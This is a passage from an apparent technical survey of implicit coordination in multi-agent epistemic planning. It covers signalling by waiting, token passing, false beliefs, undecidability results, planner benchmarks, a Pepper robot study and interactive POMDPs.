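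The same example shows that the rule is conservative. When the round robot leaves for a side node, the others cannot rule out v7 as its destination. Going straight to v7 at that point would not have guaranteed that the others could finish, so the robot might have had a good reason not to go there yet.

### Waiting as a signal

Sometimes an agent can inform its partner only by not moving. Suppose the round robot starts on v6 instead of v4 and is going to v2, where the square robot is standing. The square robot can't go to v4 first because, for all it knows, this would block its partner's way to v5. By waiting, the round robot shows that it isn't going to v5, since it could have gone there at once and left the square robot free to reach v1 or v4.

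The round robot could stay put to show that it isn't going to v5, but the agents act in no fixed order, so a robot that is deliberately waiting looks the same as one that hasn't had a chance to move. Nebel suggests adding a visible wait action that counts toward the length of a plan. A robot bound for v5 would never use it, because it already has a shorter plan that works without waiting. A robot bound for v2 has no plan in which it moves first, so the added length gives it no reason to avoid waiting. Once the round robot waits, the square robot knows that it is going to v2 and can safely finish on v4.

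Stepping onto v3 and back would convey the same information. Plans normally may not return both robots to an earlier position, but here their common knowledge has changed, so they are not in a loop.

### Partners who reason differently

Safe abduction relies on the assumption that agents choose shortest plans. Nebel requires a shortest plan at every point where the planner shifts to another agent's perspective, not just a shortest plan overall. A branching plan is measured by the length of its longest run, so it could be shortest overall and still waste moves on a shorter branch, and a partner would misread those moves.

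The basic theory does not require this. In the four-node ring described earlier, the stepping-stone theorem allows the round robot to stand on its destination and announce it only later. A partner that expects robots to announce their arrival as soon as they can would take this silence to mean that the robot is going somewhere else. Either convention can work, but both robots have to follow the same one.

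The robots also have to reason at the same level. If the round robot doesn't draw conclusions from detours, the square robot waits on v6 for a partner that can't find a plan. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous, because a round robot that reads meaning into a careless partner's moves may permanently block that partner's destination.

People may not meet this condition. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), a paper on training cooperative agents, cites experiments in which people often reasoned only a few levels deep, and less deeply when they expected inexperienced partners. It also notes that people working with a stranger can share information directly and avoid "fragile inferences" about how the stranger chooses actions. By that standard, a robot that steps aside as a signal risks being misunderstood by a person it has never met.

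The extra reasoning also complicates planning. Nebel expects the problem to remain PSPACE-complete, but the proof would need a more general stepping-stone theorem that also covers positions where a move rules out a destination. He suggests limiting the inferences to cases where an agent could have announced its arrival and didn't. Miura and Zilberstein study a related problem, in which an agent uses actions and messages to influence what an observer believes about its intentions. The observer's beliefs depend on everything the agent has done so far, and finding the best policy is intractable in the worst case.

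Forward induction would also help Lisa and Ralph with the chess piece that never stays on its target. Both ends are targets, but each agent knows only about its own end. If the left end were not a target, Lisa would know that the right end was the only one and would have no reason to move the piece left. When she first moves it left, Ralph can therefore infer that the left end is a target and let her finish. But this is one example, and Engesser and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet formalised forward induction for implicit coordination in epistemic planning.

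### Passing a token

Engesser and colleagues' own remedy is to change who may act. They add a token to the task, with these rules:

1. At the start, nobody has the token and any agent can take it.
2. Only the agent with the token can perform an ordinary action.
3. That agent can keep the token for as long as it likes or give it to another agent of its choice.
4. It is always common knowledge who has the token.

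Letting any agent take the token first matters when only some agents have a plan. In the key example, Bob can't find a working plan before Anne's call, so the task would become unsolvable if a random draw gave him the token.

With the token, Lisa and Ralph both try to go first. If Lisa gets the token, she moves the piece to the left end and keeps the token. Ralph still doesn't know that the left end is a target, but he can no longer move the piece away.

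Engesser and colleagues prove that every run is finite if all agents follow maximal policies with the lowest perspective-sensitive cost. Suppose Lisa has the token and her policy costs c. If she makes a move and keeps the token, the remaining cost is at most c − 1. If she gives the token to Ralph, the rest of her policy costs at most c − 1 from his perspective, and he will replace it only with a policy that costs no more. The cost therefore falls with every action, as it does under uniform observability, so the run must end.

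Without the token, this argument fails because Ralph may act when Lisa's plan didn't involve him, following a policy whose cost is unrelated to that of hers. The token also solves the problem with the two ladders, where Anne's policy seemed to her to have a higher cost because Bob might start first. Only one agent can act at a time, so a policy has the same cost in all the states that agent can't tell apart.

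A finite run can still fail. For example, two lazy people who hear a knock at the door could each leave the token for the other to take. Once one of them has it, they can't deadlock, because nobody else can act and any working policy must give the next action to the person with the token.

Passing the token must also have a positive cost. Otherwise, two agents could pass it back and forth forever without adding to the cost of their plans. But if passing it costs as much as any other action, an agent may prefer a laborious plan with few handovers. Engesser and colleagues mention a very small cost as a compromise, although their proofs give every action a cost of one.

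### When the holder doesn't know who should act

The token can also make a solvable task unsolvable. Suppose an agent is holding an object that one of two other agents wants, but doesn't know which agent wants it. Without a token, it can put the object on a table and let the right agent pick it up. With a token, it has to choose who acts next. If it chooses the wrong agent, and that agent doesn't know the other one wants the object, the task may reach a dead end.

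Engesser and colleagues prove that a strong policy still works with a token if it has the *knows-the-next-agent property*: after each action, unless the policy is finished, the agent who just acted can name someone with an action to perform next. According to the paper, most tasks in the literature have solutions with this property, including path finding with private destinations. Passing the token to several agents at once would help with the object on the table, but would also allow endless runs again.

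Agents who make a new plan after every action have another problem, which the paper illustrates with a football. Two agents stand on opposite sides of a building and want to get the ball onto the roof. Each can see the ball only when it is on their own side. The agent on the left has the ball but can't aim well, so a kick may land on the roof or go over it. The agent on the right never misses.

If the first kick lands the ball on the roof, the left agent can't tell and passes the token in case the ball went over. The right agent doesn't see a ball, thinks it may still be on the left, and passes the token back. They can repeat this forever, even though the first kick reached the goal.

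The remedy is to require stability by adding to the goal the condition that whoever has the token knows that the ball is on the roof. Optimally eager agents who replan then always stop, provided that a plan meeting this condition exists. In the example, such a plan requires a further action in which the left agent throws the ball safely to the right agent, who then kicks it onto the roof and knows that it is there. Engesser and colleagues note that forward induction might also help, because the right agent could consider why it had received the token and conclude that the ball must already be on the roof.

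### Is a token an agreement?

Agents can use a token without agreeing on a plan. Lisa doesn't tell Ralph which end she is aiming for, and an agent who receives the token still has to work out what to do with it. Engesser and colleagues call the token a simple *social law*, a rule that restricts what everyone may do. A designer often has to adapt other social laws to each task, but a program can add a token to any task.

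The token still requires the agents to agree on a procedure. They all have to accept the rule in advance, see who has the token, and stay still when they don't have it, even if they know a plan that would work. There must also be a way to decide who gets the token if two agents reach for it at the same time. The formal model avoids this question by assuming that actions happen one after another.

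This seems a reasonable requirement for a team of robots with the same designer. A token is less useful for a person and a robot who meet in a corridor, because they don't have one or a shared rule for passing it. The token also affects the direction as well as the order of moves. Whoever takes it first decides which end the chess piece goes to, so for Lisa and Ralph it takes the place of an agreement on the direction.

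### A partner who is mistaken

A token doesn't help an agent predict a partner who is wrong about the facts. If Anne tells Bob that the key is under the mat but later moves it to the flowerbed without his knowing, Bob will go straight to the mat.

A model that contains only knowledge can represent Bob as unsure whether Anne has moved the key, but not as wrongly certain that she hasn't. Using this model, Anne would conclude that Bob has no plan he can rely on, when he has a plan that will fail.

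Replacing knowledge with belief throughout would cause a different problem. The test would then require only that Bob *believe* that looking under the mat will get him the key. He does believe this, so Anne's plan would pass. She therefore has to use Bob's beliefs to predict what he will do and his knowledge to judge whether she can count on it working.

Pieper and colleagues address this combination in *Towards Implicit Coordination Planning with Knowledge and Belief*, a chapter in a 2025 volume honouring the logician Andreas Herzig. Thorsten Engesser's page at TU Wien lists a talk with the same title in October 2025. As its title suggests, the chapter is a step towards such a theory, and related papers show what the theory has to handle.

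One of them, *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* (Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin, 2024), describes an agent's attitude to a fact with two yes-or-no questions: whether the agent has a true belief about it, and whether the agent has a "mere belief" about it, one that doesn't amount to knowledge. The answers change as follows in a version of the story about Sally, Anne and the marble.

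| What happens | Is Sally's belief true? | Is it a mere belief? | Sally's attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sally sees the marble in the basket | yes | no | knowledge |
| Sally leaves the room | yes | yes | lucky belief |
| Anne moves the marble to a box | no | yes | false belief |
| Sally looks in through a window | yes | no | knowledge |

If the answer to both questions is no, the agent has no belief about the fact. Sally keeps believing what she last saw until she sees something new. When she looks through the window, the program changes both answers, which removes her false belief. Models of possible worlds need an extra revision mechanism to do this.

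The method also covers beliefs about beliefs. If Anne doesn't notice Sally at the window, she goes on thinking that Sally is wrong about the marble. Planning with this method is PSPACE-complete, the same as classical planning. But the method handles only two levels of belief, and its agents never forget or become less sure. It also can't represent Anne seeing that Sally isn't looking without Anne learning whether Sally's belief is true. Its plans are ordinary sequences of actions, with no check that each agent can see why its own step will work, so the method doesn't yet support coordination with the mistaken partners it can represent.

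*Simultaneous Representation of Knowledge and Belief for Epistemic Planning with Belief Revision* (Buckingham, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2020) also tracks both knowledge and belief so that agents can correct false beliefs. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) treats belief as remembered observation and shows that this approach needs care with groups, because agents can form a common belief about something that was never common knowledge among them.

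### Explaining before acting

*Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) comes closest to implicit coordination with false beliefs. In its model, each agent ranks the possible worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the worlds it finds most plausible. If new evidence rules those worlds out, the agent falls back on the next most plausible ones.

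In one example, a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a person chooses coffee or juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person thinks that any combination works. The robot can let the person choose first and then fetch the right container. If it has to go first, it can explain the rule or announce that it intends the drink to be coffee.

The robot chooses by simulating what might happen over the next three physical actions. It predicts each response by taking its partner's perspective, as in the work of Engesser and colleagues on Anne and Bob. It gives a score of zero to any action that would surprise its partner by making them revise a belief, so it has to explain first. Nebel's square robot, by contrast, takes a detour because its partner will find the move informative. Explaining takes an extra message, but the partner doesn't have to work out what a strange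 move means.

False beliefs also make such inferences less safe. Suppose the square robot is going to v1 but wrongly believes the way is blocked. Given that belief, it might reasonably step aside to v6. The round robot would conclude that the square robot isn't going to v1, stop on v2 and trap it. To prevent this, the round robot would have to compare the plans its partner *believes* are available.

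Zhang and Williams tested their program, EPike, by simulating two copies working together. They compared it with a version of an earlier program, Pike, that assumes its partner shares all its beliefs. Given enough time to plan, EPike succeeded more often on randomly generated tasks, and it failed less often throughout. When EPike didn't succeed, it had mostly run out of time before finding a good action, whereas Pike tended to act too soon and make mistakes. EPike's planning time rose sharply with the number of points the partners disagreed on.

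A robot can also plan ahead to prevent harmful misunderstandings. Favier, Shekhar and Alami note that most robots that reason about other minds deal with a person's false belief only once it has become a problem during the task. Their planner accounts in advance for the possibility that a person who is absent while the robot acts will come back with a false belief.

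## Planning programs and a robot that use the method

When EPike failed, it had usually run out of time. Any program that plans around what other agents know can run out of time, and for some tasks no amount of time is enough.

### Why no program can handle every task

A classical planner has a finite number of states to examine. Twenty yes-or-no facts give 2^20 states, or about a million, so a program could in principle check them all and report if no plan exists. When the planner must also track what agents know, the number of states can be infinite. In the puzzle of the two generals, every successful trip by the messenger creates a new epistemic state, even though the planned attack stays the same. A program that has searched a billion of these states without finding a plan still can't conclude that there is none.

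Bolander and Andersen's undecidability result rules out a shortcut that avoids searching all the states. They described planning tasks whose actions imitate a computer, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer eventually stops. No program can always determine whether another program will stop, so no program can always determine whether a plan exists.

Aucher and Bolander (2013), in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, proved a stronger result with a simpler computer, a *two-counter machine*. It has a list of numbered instructions and two counters. It can add one to a counter, subtract one, check whether a counter is zero, and jump to another instruction. They translated it into a planning task like this:

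- Chains of linked worlds represent numbers, with longer chains for larger numbers. Two chains represent the counters, and a third represents the number of the current instruction.
- Each action carries out one kind of instruction. To add one to a counter, the product update makes two copies of the next-to-last world in its chain, so the chain becomes one world longer.
- The goal is for the third chain to reach the length that represents the instruction to stop.

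The 2011 proof needed three agents and actions that change physical facts, while Aucher and Bolander's needed only two agents and actions that change only what the agents know. The problem is decidable for a single agent that always knows what it knows and what it doesn't. For such an agent, knowing that it knows something adds nothing to knowing it, so there are only finitely many different states.

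Researchers have since looked for restrictions that make the problem decidable with several agents. If preconditions and postconditions mention only physical facts, such as whether the key is under the mat, a program can always determine whether an ordinary plan exists. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settled an open case by proving that the problem is undecidable when preconditions may also mention one level of knowledge, such as "Bob doesn't know where the key is", even if actions change no physical facts. The proof uses a puzzle with blocks that each have one string of zeros and ones on top and another below. The player must line up blocks so that the top and bottom rows match, and no program can always tell whether this is possible. In the planning version, the first actions build two chains of worlds from the blocks, and later actions remove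 matching symbols from the ends.

Although the planning problem is undecidable, a program that examines all plans with one action, then all plans with two, and so on will eventually find a plan that works if one exists. If none exists, it may search forever.

### Choices and outcomes

The planners in Engesser and colleagues (2017) and Bolander and colleagues (2021) search an *AND-OR graph* for policies. An OR node is a state where the planner can choose an action, so one successful action is enough. An AND node contains all the outcomes that the action's owner considers possible, so the rest of the policy has to work for each of them.

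In the key example, the search starts after Anne has hidden the key and before she calls. The planner has two options at this OR node:

1. Bob looks under the mat. The planner shifts to his perspective and finds two outcomes, one where he has the key and one where he doesn't. No action can get him a key in the second case, so this option fails.
2. Anne calls. There is one outcome, in which Bob knows where the key is. From there, the planner has him look under the mat, and the only outcome is that he has the key.

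The planner marks the final state as solved and works backwards. An OR node is solved if at least one of its options is solved, and an AND node is solved if all its outcomes are. Once the starting node is solved, the planner extracts the policy by following a solved option at each OR node and all the outcomes at each AND node. Unlike ordinary AND-OR search, this method uses perspective shifts. Without them, the first option would have had only the successful outcome, and the planner would have accepted it.

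### Seven cards and a letter

Engesser and colleagues first tested their planner on the Russian cards problem. Alice and Bob each receive three of seven cards, numbered 0 to 6, and Eve receives the last one. Alice and Bob have to tell each other their cards using only public announcements, without Eve learning who holds any of the other six cards.

There are 140 possible deals, so the initial state has 140 worlds. To make the search feasible, the researchers fixed Alice's hand as 0, 1 and 2. They also required Alice to announce five possible hands, including her real one, and Bob to reply by announcing Eve's card. Alice chooses the four false hands from 34, which gives 46,376 possible first announcements.

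The planner took about two hours and 600 MB of memory to find a solution, in which Alice announces that she has one of these hands: 012, 034, 156, 236 or 245.

Bob can work out which hand is real. Each false hand contains two of the cards 3, 4, 5 and 6. Bob has three of those four cards, so he has at least one card from every false hand and can rule them all out. Eve's card appears in only two false hands, so three hands remain possible for her. Each of the other cards is in at least one of those three hands but not in all of them, so Eve can't tell whether Alice or Bob has it.

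Alice can find this policy without knowing Eve's card, because it works for all four cards Eve might hold. She also doesn't have to explain to Bob how to interpret the announcement. But the planner only had to choose the content of Alice's message, because the researchers had already decided that two announcements were enough and what each should be about.

The second set of tests used the letter example with more agents. In one version, whoever receives the letter learns who it is for, while in the other, agents can only check whether it is for them. Engesser and colleagues ran 100 trials for each number of agents, on random networks with mostly local connections and a few long-distance shortcuts. Agents had an average of four neighbours in the first version and two in the second.

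| Agents | Average path, receiver learns the addressee | Time in seconds | Average path, each agent has to check | Time in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 10.4 | 0.02 |
| 15 | | | 16.1 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 0.14 | 21.7 | 1.14 |
| 25 | | | 27.6 | 8.03 |
| 30 | 3.1 | 0.65 | 33.2 | 38.76 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 2.38 | | |
| 50 | 3.6 | 5.02 | | |

In the first version, the letter follows the shortest path to its addressee, and the shortcuts keep that path from growing quickly as agents are added. In the second, the letter may have to pass through every agent, so each added agent makes the plan longer. Every five extra agents multiplied the planning time by about five to nine.

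Engesser and colleagues attribute this growth to longer plans and to the number of neighbours an agent can choose from. Reasoning about knowledge wasn't the main cause. They estimate that it adds work only in proportion to the number of agents, because the initial state has one world for each possible addressee and no action adds any. Longer plans and more neighbours don't explain all of the growth, because from 40 to 50 agents the planning time more than doubled while the average path became slightly shorter. Larger networks also have more possible handovers to check and more worlds in each state, which probably accounts for the rest.

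### Treating a partner's uncertainty as chance

Since no action in the letter tests adds worlds, the number of possible states is finite. In *Implicit Coordination Using FOND Planning*, Engesser and Miller (2020) identified a large class of tasks with this property and showed how to translate implicit coordination into *fully observable nondeterministic* (FOND) planning, an established branch of planning with its own software. In FOND planning, an action may have several outcomes, but the agent always sees which one occurred.

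They require that actions never increase the agents' overall uncertainty. Roughly, if an agent can't tell two events apart, their preconditions must exclude each other. Bob's attempt to take the key meets this condition because he finds it exactly when it is there, so each world leads to at most one new world. Anne's secret choice to hide the key or keep it doesn't meet the condition, because both events are possible in the same world and Bob can't tell which one happened. The translation can still handle this case if the task starts after she has hidden the key, with both worlds already in the initial state.

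If no action adds worlds, a fixed list of yes-or-no facts can describe every state:

- whether each basic fact is true in each world
- whether each agent can tell each pair of worlds apart
- which world the planner is currently treating as the actual one

To represent a perspective shift, Engesser and Miller split each action into two steps. The first, *choose*, moves the "actual world" marker at random to any world that the action's owner can't distinguish from the current one. The second, *apply*, carries out the action there. The random choice happens only in the planner, not when the agents act.

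Suppose a policy has Bob look under the mat before Anne calls. The planner treats Bob's ignorance as randomness, so *choose* may leave the marker on the world with the key or move it to the world without one. A FOND planner accepts a policy only if it works for every random outcome, so it rejects this one. After Anne calls, Bob can rule out the world without the key, so *choose* has only one outcome and his attempt is sure to succeed.

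Deciding whether the translated task has an implicitly coordinated policy is *EXPTIME-complete*, which means that it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve in exponential time. Engesser and Miller also examined tasks in which actions have no random outcomes. Finding an ordinary plan for these is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, but finding an implicitly coordinated policy is still EXPTIME-complete. If EXPTIME contains harder problems than PSPACE, as most computer scientists believe, then checking that every agent can see why its own step will work makes planning harder even when the actions are completely predictable.

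In general, the translation gives the right answers only if the planner compares states by what the agents know in them. Two lists of facts can describe the same knowledge using different worlds. An ordinary FOND planner would treat them as different states, and might accept a policy that seems to make progress but actually loops. Path finding with private destinations doesn't have this problem, so Engesser and Miller could use an existing FOND planner, myND, without changing it.

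They tested it on tasks with two to four agents and 4 to 14 nodes, with a limit of one day per task. When myND searched without guidance, it was slower than the 2017 planner. But it could also decide where to search first by using a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. With a standard heuristic called FF, it was much faster on the larger tasks and solved the largest one, on which the 2017 planner ran out of its 32 GB of memory. Both planners still took far longer with three or four agents than with two.

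Another way to cope with many options is to sample them. *Monte-Carlo tree search* tries out possible continuations and spends more time on those that have gone well so far. In *Epistemic Multi-agent Planning Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019), Reifsteck, Engesser and colleagues applied it to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Their planner played well in games with up to eight cards, but a full game has 50. According to Perrotin's *A Logical Analysis of Hanabi*, even modeling the game in DEL is intractable, so Perrotin uses a simpler logic.

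### Recognising the same knowledge

In 2021, Bolander and colleagues returned to searching epistemic states directly and focused on recognising when two states are the same. This matters for correctness as well as speed, because uniformity requires an agent to take the same action in states where it knows exactly the same things. A program can't check this by comparing the stored states, because the same state can be stored with different numbers of worlds or different names for those worlds.

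In the coin-flip task from the 2021 paper, for example, two agents take turns flipping a coin, and each sees only the results of its own flips. After one flip each, there are four worlds, named here by the first and second results: HH, HT, TH and TT. Only the second result matters now, because it decides which side of the coin is up. But the product update keeps the first result in each world's history, so the number of worlds doubles with every flip and grows by a factor of 1,024 over ten flips.

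The algorithm that Bolander and colleagues developed, *ordered partition refinement*, removes these duplicates:

1. Group worlds that have the same basic facts and links for the same agents. Here, HH and TH form the heads group, and HT and TT form the tails group.
2. Within each group, compare which groups the links lead to, and split the group if the answers differ. From both HH and TH, the first agent's links lead to both groups and the second agent's lead only to the heads group, so there is no reason to split. The same is true of HT and TT, with the second agent's links leading only to the tails group.
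3. Repeat the second step until no group splits.
4. Replace each group with a single world.

This leaves two worlds, heads and tails, which only the first agent can't tell apart. These two worlds describe the situation completely, and the state will still have two worlds after every later flip.

Computer scientists already used partition refinement to find the smallest version of a state, but two states with the same content could still have different names for their worlds. The 2021 algorithm also numbers the groups in a fixed order at each step. Two states in which the agents know the same things therefore become identical, including the names of their worlds. The planner can assign actions to these standard forms, which guarantees uniformity, and quickly check whether it has already examined a state.

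Bolander and colleagues compared their new planner with the same planner without refinement and with the 2017 planner. They tested all three on the coin-flip task and on path finding with private destinations, giving each up to 48 hours. On the coin-flip task, the new planner's time grew roughly linearly with the number of flips, while the other two planners' times grew exponentially.

In path finding, the 2017 planner was faster on small tasks but slower with three or more agents and at least ten cells, and it ran out of time on the three largest tasks. With refinement, the new planner was 19 times faster than the 2017 planner on the largest task, presumably the largest that both could finish. Without refinement, it was about 43 times faster with four agents and 16 cells. Refinement couldn't help because path finding never produces two versions of the same state. The new planner was faster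 because it stored and looked up states more efficiently, and refinement reduced that speedup.

The comparison left out the FOND translation with the FF heuristic, which had also outperformed the 2017 planner on large tasks, so it is unclear which of the two newer methods is faster.

### A robot that works with a person

Bolander and colleagues also connected their planner to Pepper, a humanoid robot. Two cameras track people, objects and movements, and the robot follows a loop:

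1. It computes a policy from its own perspective.
2. It observes what it and the person do and updates the epistemic state after each action.
3. If the policy gives it an action, it carries it out. If the policy relies on the person to act, it waits.
4. If the person does something the policy doesn't cover, it makes a new plan.

The update in the second step combines prediction with observation. If the robot looks into a box, the product update produces one outcome where the missing object is there and one where it isn't. The robot then uses its cameras to determine which outcome is real and discards the other.

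In one scenario, the robot and a person are each looking for a particular cube. There are four cubes in four closed boxes, and the robot and the person can each reach only two boxes. The robot's policy is to look into the boxes it can reach and tell the person if it finds their cube. If it finds a cube that nobody is looking for, it says nothing. The researchers didn't have to program a rule about when to speak, because the planner includes an announcement only if the goal requires it.

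The other scenario is path finding with private destinations, on a small grid marked on the floor with tape. The robot and the person can't tell each other where they are going.

The robot does, however, use coloured lights to show the person when they may move, because the planner assumes that only one agent moves at a time and the cameras have to register actions in the right order. This signal isn't part of the plan. It has much the same function as the token described earlier, except that the robot controls it.

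The loop could also leave the robot and the person waiting for each other. The published algorithm chooses a plan with the lowest cost but has no rule for breaking ties. If it picks a plan in which the person acts first, the robot will wait, even if the person expects the robot to start. An eager robot would choose a plan in which it acts first.

These scenarios show that the planner can work with real cameras and a real person. The benchmarks measured only computing time. The paper reports no success rate over repeated trials, no comparison with a simpler robot and no study of how people responded. It therefore doesn't show that people work faster or make fewer mistakes with this robot than with one that doesn't take their perspective, or that they find it less awkward. The example of a robot telling a woman her glasses are in her hands explains why perspective-taking might matter, but nobody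 tested it on users.

Bolander and colleagues note that, besides being unable to represent false beliefs, the planner can't find policies that repeat an action until it succeeds and has to store every possible world explicitly.

### Planners in 2025 and 2026

Storing possible worlds still takes a lot of computing resources. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025) write in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* that only a few planners can handle epistemic planning without restrictions, and that these often need too many resources to be practical. Most of them also search without estimating which states are closer to the goal.

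Briglia and colleagues train a neural network designed for graphs to supply this estimate. Their program first explores some tasks and records how many steps each state is from the nearest goal. The network learns to use a state's worlds and links to predict this distance. The planner examines the most promising states first. A bad prediction usually only slows the search, because the planner still checks whether its actions reach the goal. In their tests, the planner handled larger problems than standard search methods could.

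However, this planner searches for ordinary plans, not implicitly coordinated ones, so it would accept a plan in which Bob looks under the mat even if Anne never calls him. The learned estimates might also speed up a planner that shifts perspective, but that planner would have to apply them to branching policies.

Other planners store the actual situation and calculate what each agent can see in it, instead of storing possible worlds. An agent knows a fact if it is true and the agent can see it. For anything out of sight, the agent keeps believing what it last saw unless it sees evidence of a change. To find out what Anne thinks Bob believes, the program works out what Anne has seen and then what Bob has seen according to her, much as in a double perspective shift. The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of levels of nesting.

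Hu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Static Assumptions*, extend this approach to things that change by themselves. An agent that sees a value of 1, looks away, and then sees 3 two steps later can infer that it was 2 in between and will be 4 next. In one of their motivating examples, a truck driver sees a pedestrian about to cross the road, realises that the truck is blocking another driver's view, and signals to that driver without being asked. They tested the approach on Grapevine, a standard benchmark about sharing secrets, rather than on traffic, and used the simplest kind of complete search, without any heuristic.

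These programs can work out a partner's point of view with little computation, but they don't necessarily use it to predict what the partner will do. In an example from *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, two agents take turns looking at a number in a box, with the goal of sharing the belief that the number is less than 3. In the four-step plan, the first agent looks, it steps back, a hidden third agent subtracts one from the number, and the second agent looks. The planner assigns the subtraction to the hidden agent without checking whether that agent has any reason to do it or knows what it will achieve.

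To produce implicitly coordinated plans, such a planner would have to take the perspective of each action's owner before that action and check that the rest of the plan works from that perspective. It would also need to branch. If Bob has never seen where the key is, the program records the key's location as unknown, but a policy needs a list of places the key could be and an action for each.

Of these programs, the 2017 planner, the FOND translation, the Monte-Carlo planner and the 2021 planner are designed for implicit coordination. They are difficult to test against newer planners, partly because many programs have their own input format. In *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language*, Burigana and Fabiano (2026) propose a common DEL-based language for describing epistemic planning tasks, so that researchers can run different planners on the same problems.

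## Predicting a partner with probabilities

The logical planners accept only plans that are certain to reach the goal if everyone follows them, so Anne has to call Bob about the key. A planner that uses probabilities can accept some risk. Anne would estimate how likely Bob is to look under the mat without being told, then choose the action with the best average result, which might be not to call.

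### When waiting becomes worse than acting

Suppose somebody knocks, and Anne and Bob are in separate rooms and have to decide at the same moment whether to get up. An answered door is worth 10 points to them as a team, and each person who gets up costs the team 2 points. (These numbers are only an illustration.) If Bob gets up with probability p, Anne can expect:

- 10 − 2 − 2p = 8 − 2p points if she goes, because the door is sure to open but Bob may get up as well
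- p × (10 − 2) = 8p points if she waits, because everything then depends on Bob

| Probability that Bob goes | Anne goes | Anne waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Waiting is worse than acting if p is below 0.8. In general, if success adds V to the result and the effort of getting up subtracts c, the threshold is 1 − c/V. Bob's expected effort lowers the results of waiting and acting by the same amount, so the threshold would be the same if Anne counted only her own effort.

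A lazy Anne acts as if p, the probability that Bob will go, were 1, and a naively eager Anne acts as if it were 0. Using probabilities lets her act on any value in between, and how much she relies on Bob then also depends on how much the visit is worth. If the visitor is bringing urgent medicine worth 200 points, she should wait only if she is more than 99% sure that Bob will go. If the visitor is bringing leaflets worth 2.5 points, being 20% sure is enough.

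### Two people who learn from each other

Anne can estimate p from experience. Suppose she thinks Bob is either prompt, getting up 90% of the time, or reluctant, getting up 20% of the time, and that both are equally likely. Her first estimate of p is 0.55, so she goes. If she meets Bob in the hall, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 0.77, still too low for her to rely on him. After a second meeting it is 0.87, so she waits the next time. If Bob then leaves the visitor standing outside, Anne loses that visitor, but her estimate falls to 0.70 and she goes again, without needing a special rule to recover from the mistake.

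However, if Bob reasons about Anne in exactly the same way, they always make the same choice, so neither ever does the job alone. Over the first ten visits, they both get up six times and both stay in their chairs four times. Each assumes the other has fixed habits, when the other is adjusting too. To do better, Anne needs to model Bob as someone who reasons about her.

### Beliefs about a partner's beliefs

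*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduced *interactive POMDPs* for this purpose. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a single agent that can't see everything. It specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and observations, the probabilities that connect them, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each state, and the agent updates it after each action and observation. A partner can appear in this model only as noise, a fixed chance that the world changes by itself.

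In an interactive POMDP, the agent also has probabilities for different models of its partner. A model can be as simple as "Bob goes 90% of the time", or it can describe a rational agent with its own beliefs, abilities and preferences. Bob's beliefs may in turn include models of Anne, which include models of Bob, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make this computable by stopping at a fixed level:

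- A level-0 belief assigns a probability to each state of the world. Any partner is noise.
- A level-1 belief assigns a probability to each pair of a state and a level-0 model of the partner.
- A level-l belief assigns a probability to each pair of a state and a model of the partner at level l − 1 or below.

An agent i with a partner j has beliefs in Δ(S) at level 0, where S is the set of states and Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over a set X. At each higher level l, its beliefs are in Δ(S × M_j,l−1), where M_j,l−1 is the set of models of j up to level l − 1.

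The planner starts at the bottom. It solves the level-0 models as ordinary POMDPs to find out how a level-0 partner would act, uses those predictions to solve the level-1 models, and continues upwards. At the top, agent i chooses the action a_i with the highest value of

Σ b_i(s, m_j) × Σ Pr(a_j | m_j) × R_i(s, a_i, a_j) + the expected value of later steps.

The first sum runs over all pairs of a state s and a partner model m_j, weighted by i's belief b_i, and the second runs over the actions a_j that this partner might take. R_i is i's reward. The example of Anne and Bob's door has only one state and no later steps, so the formula gives 8 − 2p for going and 8p for waiting.

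After acting, the agent updates its beliefs about the world and the partner together. For each model of the partner, it works out what the partner probably did, how the world would have changed, and what the partner would have observed and concluded. It then gives more weight to the combinations of world state and partner model that fit its own observation.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with two agents facing two doors. An agent gains 10 points for opening the door with a prize behind it and loses 100 for opening the door with a tiger behind it. An agent that listens loses 1 point and hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger is again placed at random. Suppose both agents start with no information, both listen, and the first hears a growl on the left. It is 85% sure that the tiger is there. It can also calculate that its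 partner heard a growl on the left with probability 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%.

An agent needs to estimate what its partner will do because everything it has heard so far becomes useless once the partner opens a door. A planner that treats the partner as noise expects it to open each door with probability 0.1 at every step. In one three-step example, a level-1 agent that has heard a growl and no creaking door expects its partner to keep listening with probability 0.966. It can therefore trust the growl more, and its plans are worth more on average. However, these two agents don't share a goal. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi designed the method for self-interested agents, and it applies to cooperative ones as a special case.

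Each extra level of nesting greatly increases the computation. With M models at each level, a planner at level l has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, so ten models mean about 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Solving even one POMDP is PSPACE-hard if the number of steps is limited and undecidable if it isn't. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (Hoang and Low, 2013) describes two further difficulties that nesting makes worse: the partner may have infinitely many possible beliefs, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the length of the plan. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the first difficulty by keeping only a random sample of possible beliefs at each level, but this doesn't reduce the number of policies.

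### Everything depends on level 0

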